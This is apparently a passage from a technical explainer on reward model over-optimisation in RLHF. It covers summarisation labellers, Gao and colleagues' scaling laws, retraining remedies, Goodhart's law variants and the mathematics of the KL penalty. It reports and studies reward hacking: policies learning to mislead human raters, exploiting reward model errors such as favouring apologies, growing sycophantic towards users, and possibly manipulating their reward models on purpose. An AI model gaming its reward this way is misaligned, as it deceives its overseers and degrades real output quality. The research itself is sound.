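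Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this fully explained why labellers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, because a copied sentence is quick to verify and almost certain to be accurate. The project collected labels continuously during training, which made it hard to detect poor labelling in time. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model fits those people's judgements.

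Later evidence is mixed. The 2020 team's more carefully trained labellers also preferred copied sentences when rating summaries of news articles. The researchers read a sample of the judgements and mostly agreed with them. They then examined 20 cases in which labellers had rated the copied sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference summary on the seven-point scale. In 13, the reference left out a key point of the article, often because its writer had assumed that readers would see the headline. In 10, it included information that was not in the article.

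On Reddit posts, the 2019 labellers preferred a post's opening sentences to the reference summary 97% of the time, while in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues reported that simple copying did poorly with their labellers. The two projects also filtered posts and limited summary length differently, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a difference this large suggests that the choice and training of labellers can determine which policy is rated best. If the 2020 team had kept the 2019 labellers, the ratings of a policy that drifted towards copying might have kept rising as optimisation increased.

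### The dispute over misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans Via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to convince people that wrong answers are right. The tasks included answering questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, and writing programs. After training, the models were better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. If that happened to a summariser, human ratings would rise along with the proxy score, but accuracy would not.

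Other researchers who had planned to build on the paper examined its code and published a critique. In the story task, the software cut each story to 482 tokens before the policy saw it, although the model could read 4,096. The critics had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that most no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward model saw only the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, not the story. When the policy can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, training rewards persuasive arguments much more than accurate ones.

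The critics first reproduced the original pattern with a general-purpose reward model, in which the proxy score rose and accuracy fell somewhat. Their policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to a policy model that could read more text, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, the proxy score and accuracy rose together.

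The critics blame the failure on the missing text, but one of their own experiments shows that missing text was not sufficient to cause it. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy dropped sharply, yet the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return. The older model or its prompting must therefore have contributed. The critics also tested only one of the paper's settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

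In reply, Wen and colleagues say that popular training software often truncates text, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. They also call the experiment a model organism, a system that researchers build to study a failure. The critics object that the paper presented its set-up as standard practice and never mentioned the missing text. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The two sides still disagree about whether normal RLHF produces an effect close to the reported size.

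Raters in the 2020 summarisation work had much better conditions. The posts were at most 512 tokens long, and raters could read the whole post before choosing a summary. They also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, which helped expose ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Someone rating summaries of a 300-page report would be far less likely to notice an invented detail.

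## Experiments in which a reward model stands in for people

Measuring the curve finely with human labellers would take tens of thousands of comparisons. Suppose labellers prefer one policy's summaries to the references 60% of the time, and a slightly more optimised policy's 62% of the time. For that gap to be twice its standard error, labellers must make about 4,800 comparisons for each policy. A curve with 20 such points would need about 96,000 comparisons, more than the 64,832 in the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released. Measuring how the curve changes with the size of the reward model would require a new curve for each size.

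### The gold reward model

The reward model that Gao and colleagues used in place of labellers, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had originally trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. The experiments used the same task, so the policy answered many kinds of request and did not only summarise. They ran in four steps:

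1. The starting model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold reward model scored both. The response with the higher gold score counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 labelled comparisons, of which the team held back 10% for validation.
2. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the other 90,000. Their training data recorded which response had won but not the gold scores.
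3. The team optimised a 1.2B policy against a proxy reward model, using either best-of-N or PPO.
4. The gold and proxy reward models both scored the policy's responses at increasing distances from the starting model.

In this experiment the gold score is true quality by definition, and measuring it takes only computing time. The team shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A policy with an average gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation better than the starting model. Except in one separate set of experiments, the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so how far a policy drifted depended mainly on how long it had trained.

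### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, doubling the change quadruples the divergence, so d grows roughly in proportion to the change itself. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − β_bon · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β_RL · log d)

The coefficients α, β_bon and β_RL come from fitting the curves, and each method has its own α. (β_bon and β_RL are unrelated to the KL coefficient β.) The α term is a gain proportional to distance, and the other term is a loss that eventually exceeds it. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β_bon).

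The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope is zero:

R′(d) = α − β_RL · log d − β_RL = 0

log d* = α/β_RL − 1

d* = exp(α/β_RL − 1)

Substituting d* into the formula gives a peak gain of β_RL × d*. The gain falls to zero when log d = α/β_RL. At that point d is e times d*, and the KL divergence in nats is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves in three cases with α = 1.

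| β_RL | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone (nats) | Score at 250 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55 | −6.0 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 | −1.6 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 | +2.7 |

In the middle row, quality peaks near 20 nats and returns to its starting level near 148. At 250 nats, which is how far the policy that wrote the rude summaries had drifted, quality is well below that of the starting model. The peak is very sensitive to β_RL because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β_RL. Reducing β_RL by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3, moves the peak to a distance in nats more than five times as large.

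The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Whatever the formula's coefficients, stopping at half the peak's KL keeps 95% of the peak gain, and stopping at twice the peak's KL keeps 92%. With larger errors, stopping late loses much more than stopping early. Stopping at 1/7.4 of the peak's KL still keeps 74% of the gain, while stopping at 7.4 times the peak's KL loses all of it. If the formula is right, a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should stop early.

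The best-of-N formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. The team chose it using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the gold scores well when they extended best-of-N to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several forms, and it cannot be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

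*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences in place of gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-N form, fit about as well as the formula. The evidence that the curve rises and then falls is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the formula, and estimates far beyond the measured range depend on which form is right.

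In their simulation, Gao and colleagues also found, consistent with the 2020 finding, that PPO drifts further than best-of-N for a similar result. PPO used more KL during both the improvement and the later decline. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

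Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. In the reinforcement learning fits, the same α worked for every reward model size, and only β_RL changed, falling smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore corresponds to a lower row in the table, where the peak is later and higher.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Averaged over reward model sizes, the loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000, while a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 (log 2). Training on the same 2,000 four times gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, so improvement required new comparisons, not just more training steps. Larger reward models did not pass this threshold much earlier than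 small ones. That contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be an artefact of their set-up.

Earlier researchers could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using newer models, with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with each. That score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

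Their simplified theory explains why the growth might be so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M random responses is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of M.

Under the fitted law, the dataset would have to grow to about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the gain from going from 600 to 300,000. That extrapolation is fragile because, for the 0.6B proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (it explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%) and would put the figure at 150 million. The larger proxies favoured √(log M) more clearly. The team also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts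 and the largest 1,000. Some of the apparent effect of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

Gao and colleagues optimised the 1.2B policy and a 6B policy against the same reward model and found that policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6B policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy did not find the reward model's errors sooner, although one might have expected it to. With only two sizes, the experiment could easily have missed a trend.

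### Retraining the reward model

The proxy reward models in these simulations were trained only once, on the starting model's responses, and the policy's responses then became less like those. A natural remedy is to label fresh samples from the current policy, train a new reward model on them, and continue optimising.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round contributes (d/k)(α − β_RL · log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

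R(d) = d(α − β_RL · log d + β_RL · log k)

Using k rounds instead of one adds β_RL · d · log k to the score. In the invented example with β_RL = 0.4, reaching 20 nats in four rounds would add about 2.5 to the single-round score of 1.8. Reaching 250 nats in four rounds would raise the score from −1.6 to about +7.1.

The prediction assumes that α and β_RL are the same in every round and that the distances d add across rounds. Because distances add rather than divergences, each of four rounds on the way to 20 nats would cover about 1.3 nats. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when there are too many rounds or the rounds are too short. It must fail at some point, because under it a policy that stopped at the peak of every round would gain 1.8 per round without limit.

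*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, tests retraining directly. They ran four rounds with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million, and proxy reward models of 70 million or 160 million, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, they stayed positive even at high KL when the policy restarted from the starting model each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every design they tried still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

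The best design trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. By the fourth round this was about four times as much data as in the first, so some of the design's advantage probably came from the extra data. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, still did much better than the first reward model, so fresh samples also helped by themselves.

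The best design also restarted the policy from the starting model every round, whereas the formula assumes that the policy carries on from where the last round ended. When the team let the policy carry on, it over-optimised in the early rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its outputs had become less varied, which left less for the next reward model to select from. This shows that α and β_RL can change a great deal between rounds, but it does not refute the formula for rounds that stop before their peak.

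Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refitted the proxy reward model partway through training without collecting new labels. They reused the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of summaries that the current policy was more likely to write. They tested this on the Reddit summarisation task with an 8B gold reward model. Over three seeds, the gold reward model preferred a 1B policy's summaries to the references 73.6% of the time with two refits, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

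Much of that gain may have come from a change to the KL penalty. At each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also made the penalty measure drift from the current policy instead of the starting model. In a single-seed comparison, this change raised the preference rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the old reward model still in place, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very weak, because the team raised each weight to the power 0.001 to keep it stable. A pair that the policy had made a million times more probable therefore counted at most 1.4% more. A reward model refitted this way is close to a second model trained on the same data, and switching to it may help simply because its errors are slightly different.

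They also found that refitting more often gave worse results, although the formula predicts that more rounds over the same distance should help. They suspect that PPO's value function, which they reset at every refit, needed time to become accurate again.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a 9B policy after every 64 comparisons. A reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the responses in place of people. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their policy matched one whose reward model had learned from 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. This result cannot be attributed to frequent retraining alone, because the method also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used it to choose which responses to compare.

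Asghari and colleagues also report that earlier methods of continuous updating "tank" after a certain number of batches, even though they keep receiving fresh labels. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. A constant contains no information about quality, so the collapse probably came from how the policy was updated rather than from errors in the reward model. A fall in quality late in training is therefore not always caused by over-optimisation.

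In all three experiments, the labels came from a judge that did not change. Some newer methods update the reward model with less outside input, or none. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the reward model and the policy can then settle on shared shortcuts. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that improves the two models in turn. It reports gains on several benchmarks but lists over-optimisation as a risk if the rounds continue without limit.

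### Splitting the human data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) uses a related design that needs no gold reward model. The researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one and used the other only to test it. According to Lambert, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test reward model after about 150,000 training samples.

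This test uses real human preferences, and any developer with a set of comparisons can run it. It detects errors that only one of the reward models has, such as those caused by the particular comparisons in its half. But the two halves come from the same labellers judging the same kinds of text, so the test misses errors that both reward models share, such as a bias towards length. The 150,000 mark is therefore best read as the latest point at which over-optimisation began. A test score that stops rising is weaker evidence of over-optimisation than one that falls.

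### What a simulated judge leaves out

The simulations measure the gap between the proxy reward model and the gold reward model that supplies its labels. Human labels add a second gap, between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this second gap the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Similarly, a gold reward model that perfectly matched the 2019 labellers, who preferred copied sentences, would have scored summaries with more copying as better.

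The gold reward model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-N answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold reward model scored it 0.48. At N = 30,000, the proxy selected a worse answer, about potholes damaging passing vehicles, and the gold reward model scored it 0.55. One riddle is weak evidence about the average over many prompts, but it shows that a higher gold score does not always mean a better answer.

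Mistakes like this matter most if the two reward models share them, because the simulated peak will then come too late. In the 2022 experiments, both were GPT-3 models with similar training, and Gao and colleagues note that correlation between the two could keep the results from applying to people.

Noise in the labels seems to be a smaller problem. The 2022 gold reward model's labels always favoured the response with the higher score, whereas human labellers often disagree. Aouad and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with about a third of the labels reversed at random, and the peak gold score still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way.

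## Why high scores select for the reward model's errors

Human raters and gold reward models both traced a curve on which quality rises with optimisation and then falls. The usual explanation has four steps:

1. Researchers fit the reward model to comparisons from a narrow range of outputs.
2. Those comparisons leave its errors on other outputs unconstrained.
3. Training moves the policy towards high scores wherever they lie.
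4. The policy therefore settles on outputs whose scores are inflated.

Step 1 holds for the 2020 summariser, whose rude summaries were far outside the range that rm3's training comparisons covered. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the reward model's error depends on the policy's training, because each policy update changes the outputs on which the reward model must extrapolate.

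Step 2 requires only that the reward model overrate some unfamiliar outputs, which is easy to believe given how many summaries are possible. The comparisons don't fix the scores of unfamiliar text, but a neural network doesn't assign those scores at random, and the 2020 reward models worked fairly well on news articles they had never trained on. The direction of the errors also matters. A reward model that gave low scores to everything unfamiliar would be wrong about many good summaries, but it would be safe to train against because the policy would gain nothing by writing unfamiliar text.

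The search is narrower than step 3 implies. Best-of-N chooses only among summaries the starting model writes, and PPO can reinforce only what the policy has already sampled. PPO reaches errors far from the starting model's usual output through a series of small changes that each tend to raise the score, so it may never find an overrated summary that no such series leads to. An overrated pattern is easier to find if ordinary responses sometimes contain it, as they do apologies. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

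Step 4 is a matter of statistics. Suppose 1,000 summaries of a post are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, but the error on the highest-scoring summary will be about 3.2 on average. When the summaries also differ in quality, picking the highest score selects for quality and error together. Since the proxy score is quality plus error,

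change in quality = change in proxy score − change in error

When the score rises, quality falls only if the error grows by more than the score does, so an explanation of over-optimisation has to show how the error can grow that much.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) attribute to Keith Hoskin the more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Neither version implies that the quality being measured gets worse, since it can stay level or even improve while the proxy stops being informative.

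Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the relationship can break down.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. The highest-scoring of many summaries is probably good, but its score is probably also inflated by error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

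In *extremal* Goodhart, extreme scores occur where the relationship seen in ordinary outputs breaks down. One cause is a fit too simple to hold outside the observed range. Longer summaries may always be better between 24 and 48 tokens, but a 500-token text is too long to serve as a summary. The other cause is a change of regime, such as from competent to garbled prose. Naming more of a post's people and objects is a sign of good coverage when the prose is competent, but in garbled prose the names no longer form statements about the post.

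*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. A careful summariser tends to keep the writer's request for advice, so requests may be more common in good summaries. Adding "What should I do?" to the summary of a story that doesn't ask for anything doesn't improve the summary, yet the version with the question usually scored higher under the final 1.3B reward model.

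The *adversarial* variant involves another agent with its own aims. A labeller who earns a fixed fee per comparison might always choose the summary that copies the post, because copying is quick to check. A policy could also manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were not capable enough to do this, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for models that could.

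Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their gold scores mainly to the extremal variant and much of the earlier shortfall to the regressional one. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test the variants separately. The two worked cases below show why this inference is reasonable.

### Independent noise

Suppose a summary's proxy score is the sum of its quality and an error, and that these are independent standard normal variables. If the score is 4, the expected quality and expected error are equal because the two variables are independent and have the same distribution. Each is therefore 2, or half of the score.

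Gao and colleagues prove the general formula. If both variables are normal and independent with mean 0,

expected quality = proxy score × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

where V stands for variance. If the error has three times the variance of quality, a score of 4 implies an expected quality of 1. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always implies higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds when quality is normal and the error, whatever its distribution, stays within narrow bounds.

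The table applies the standard normal case to best-of-N.

| N | Average proxy score of the chosen summary | Its average quality | Average quality with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Successive tenfold increases in N raise quality by 0.69, 0.52 and 0.43, so the gains shrink but quality never falls. The gains would shrink even with a perfect proxy, because exceptional summaries are rare. The noise reduces the possible gain by about 29% at every N.

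*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Here the correction halves every score, which makes expectations accurate but doesn't change which summary ranks first. It affects the choice only if the reward model is noisier about some summaries than others. A score of 4 with an error variance of 1 implies a quality of 2, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 2.4, so the summary with the lower score is the better choice.

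Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that quality and error are independent. With a and b as the variances of quality and error, and c as their covariance, expected quality among outputs above a high threshold grows in proportion to

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that quality varies more than error (a > b), which makes this slope positive. They also show that the correlation between score and quality among the selected outputs shrinks towards zero even as quality keeps rising, which they call "benign" Goodhart. So if scores no longer predict ratings among the top outputs, that alone does not show over-optimisation.

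Without their assumption, the slope can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so higher scores imply worse summaries on average. But for jointly normal variables, expected quality is a straight line in the score, so it cannot rise and then fall as the score increases.

Errors with rare, enormous values behave differently. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Even then, an error that is independent of the goal cannot make the summaries above a score threshold worse on average than the whole set, because a better summary clears the threshold at least as often as a worse one, whatever the error's distribution. The rude summaries were clearly worse than the starting model's. PPO does more than select, so some of that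 damage could have had other causes, but the natural reading is that the reward model's errors were largest on bad text.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of this kind in which quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when quality is low. As the threshold rises, expected quality falls to zero, its minimum. They built the link between low quality and large error into the example, so it shows that such a fall is possible but doesn't show that reward models have such errors.

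### Scores outside the training range

A fit that is too simple can link high scores to errors even if no one builds that link in. Let t be the amount of detail in a summary of fixed length, and let true quality be t − t²/10. More detail helps at first, but eventually makes the summary too crammed to read. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of summaries with t between 0 and 2, and it learned the rule that quality equals t.

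| t | Proxy score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | −2.4 | 14.4 |

At a score of t, the error is t²/10, which is at most 0.4 within the training range. Each extra unit of score adds about t/5 to the error, so error accounts for 20% of a small gain in score at t = 1 and all of it at t = 5. Quality peaks at t = 5 and then falls, because the error grows faster than the proxy score. Raters in 2020 also saw quality rise and then fall as the proxy score kept climbing.

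A closer fit within the training range barely helps outside it. The line 0.8t + 0.05 is off by at most 0.05 between t = 0 and t = 2, an eighth of the earlier line's maximum error there. But at t = 12 it gives a score of 9.65 to a summary whose true quality is −2.4.

*Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases. Although the change in this example is gradual, almost nothing in the training range indicates that it will happen.

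### Why held-out accuracy does not protect

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of training. The reward model in the example above correctly ranks two summaries with different amounts of detail, t₁ and t₂, whenever t₁ + t₂ is below 10. Every pair from the training range meets that condition, so the model's accuracy on noiseless held-out pairs is 100%. Its accuracy falls to 0% on pairs in which both values exceed 5.

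*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's outputs. Held-out comparisons from the training distribution measure only how well the model predicts preferences on that distribution.

The missed errors can also lie inside the range if they are rare. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a starting model that occasionally writes a bad output which the reward model overrates. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the starting model's summaries are bad. Good summaries have a true quality of 0 and bad ones −1, but the reward model scores the good ones 0 and the bad ones 1. The reward model then misorders only about 2% of random pairs from the starting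 model.

The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the weight on the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. If 1% of the starting model's summaries are bad and the reward model scores them one point higher than the rest, this policy writes bad summaries 60% of the time at β = 0.2 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. A test set of the starting model's summaries therefore gives little indication of how often the trained policy will write bad ones.

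Loss on held-out comparisons may still help a developer choose between reward models trained in the same way. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. However, they measured this at best-of-1,000, only about 6 nats from the starting model.

### Theorems on proxy error and regret

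Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that combines a reward model's error with the distance the policy moves. Their regret is the shortfall of the trained policy against the policy that the same training would have produced with true quality as the reward. They measure both policies by true quality minus the KL penalty. With β as the KL coefficient (the paper uses the symbol for its inverse), the bound is

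regret ≤ C × V / (2β)

V is the variance of the reward model's error over the labelling distribution, which is the distribution of outputs that people label. C, the coverage factor, is the largest factor by which the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy in a continuous family between them makes an output more probable than the labelling distribution does. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible outputs, training that reaches the exact optimum of the penalised reward, and a labelling distribution that gives some probability to everything the starting model can write.

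If people label only the starting model's outputs, the coverage factor C grows very quickly as the policy drifts from that model. The largest log-ratio can't be smaller than the average log-ratio, so C is at least e raised to the KL divergence. At 18 nats, that is about 66 million. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 at β = 0.05, the error's standard deviation would have to be about 0.00001 or less, and no reward model comes near that. The 2020 policy at 18 nats was still good, so a large C allows failure without making it likely.

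Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that omit some of the attributes a person values. The person prefers more of every attribute, but increasing any of them uses up a shared resource, and each has a lowest possible value. The proxy increases with the attributes it includes and ignores the rest. If optimisation settles at a single point, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because reducing it frees resources to increase an included one.

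Their main theorem gives the condition under which this must do harm. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must make the state either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy leaves utility at or below that level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

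"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of their values, and the sum of the squared values cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to 0, for a utility of 14.1. This lowers utility if the system began with values of 3, 3, 6 and 6, which sum to 18, but raises it if each value began at 2, for a sum of 8.

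The 48-token limit makes summarisation somewhat similar to the theorem's setting, since words spent on a plea leave less room for facts. But a summary can only be so inaccurate or rude, which limits the loss the theorem can predict. A learned reward model may also underweight an attribute rather than omit it. Gao and colleagues note that their curves resemble the theorem's result, but this doesn't establish that omitted attributes caused them.

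### Whether over-optimisation is inevitable

Some shortfall between proxy score and quality is unavoidable for an inexact reward model, but a decline in quality is not. If the policy earns at least as high an average proxy score as the best available policy, then

loss of quality ≤ average error under the trained policy − average error under the best policy

where error means proxy score minus true quality. The reward model can be badly wrong about text that neither policy writes. It is enough for its average error to be similar under both, which is a far weaker requirement than accuracy on all possible text.

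One way to address this problem is to widen the training data. In the example with detail, the team could collect new comparisons when the policy reaches summaries with t between 4 and 6. The best straight-line fit to true quality on that interval is flat, so a reward model refitted there would no longer push the policy past the peak at 5. A model that could fit a curve would learn the whole relationship from comparisons spread between 0 and 8.

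Dandapanthula and colleagues tested whether it matters in practice which outputs are labelled, comparing the starting model's outputs with outputs that training might come to favour. For the second kind, they used a method they call envelope sampling, in which they took a policy already optimised against the uncorrected judge and gave extra weight to its rarer outputs. The theory behind this method assumes that true quality lies within a set distance of the judge's scores, an assumption developers usually can't verify.

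In one experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could calculate the optimised policy exactly. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimisation against the judge and 37.7% afterwards. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's own answers left the error rate above 33%, while correcting it with 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced the rate to 2.1%.

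The other experiment is closer to summarisation. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge scored the notes for completeness, which led it to overrate notes with invented vital signs. Another model then rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes. When those eight came from the starting model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%, and average quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from envelope sampling, the share after training was 1.0% and average quality was 0.658.

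Better-chosen labels prevented the decline but produced almost no improvement over the untrained model. The quality reference was also a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so errors it shares with the judge would go undetected.

Even well-chosen labels are limited, and Aouad and colleagues argue that the information in the preference data constrains how much true reward a policy can attain. Another remedy comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which any gain in the proxy is a real gain if the optimiser holds every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly. Applying this to summaries would require holding constant the qualities that the reward model fails to measure, and nobody has a list of them. Keeping the whole policy close to the starting model is a cruder substitute that doesn't need such a list.

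## What the KL penalty does, mathematically

The KL penalty lowers the policy's reward for writing a summary more often than the starting model would. How well it protects against a bad summary depends on how likely the starting model was to write that summary and how highly the reward model scores it. Both quantities appear in an exact formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward.

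### The best policy under the penalised reward

Take a single post, and leave it out of the notation. The average penalised reward of a policy π is a sum over every possible summary y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_SFT(y) ) ]

The score r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), so it can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / [ π_SFT(y) e^(r(y)/β) ] )

The products in square brackets do not sum to one. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a probability distribution:

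π*(y) = π_SFT(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. Ziegler and colleagues stated this result without deriving it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives the short proof. If the network cannot represent π* exactly, the same proof shows that the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*.

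For any two summaries a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_SFT(a) / π_SFT(b) ] × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The starting model sets the initial odds between two summaries, and the gap in their scores determines the factor that multiplies those odds. A summary with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its score, but a language model normally gives every string some probability, however small.

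### The formula as Bayesian updating

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of new evidence and then rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as the prior, e^(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. On this view, reinforcement learning approximates a posterior that nobody can compute directly.

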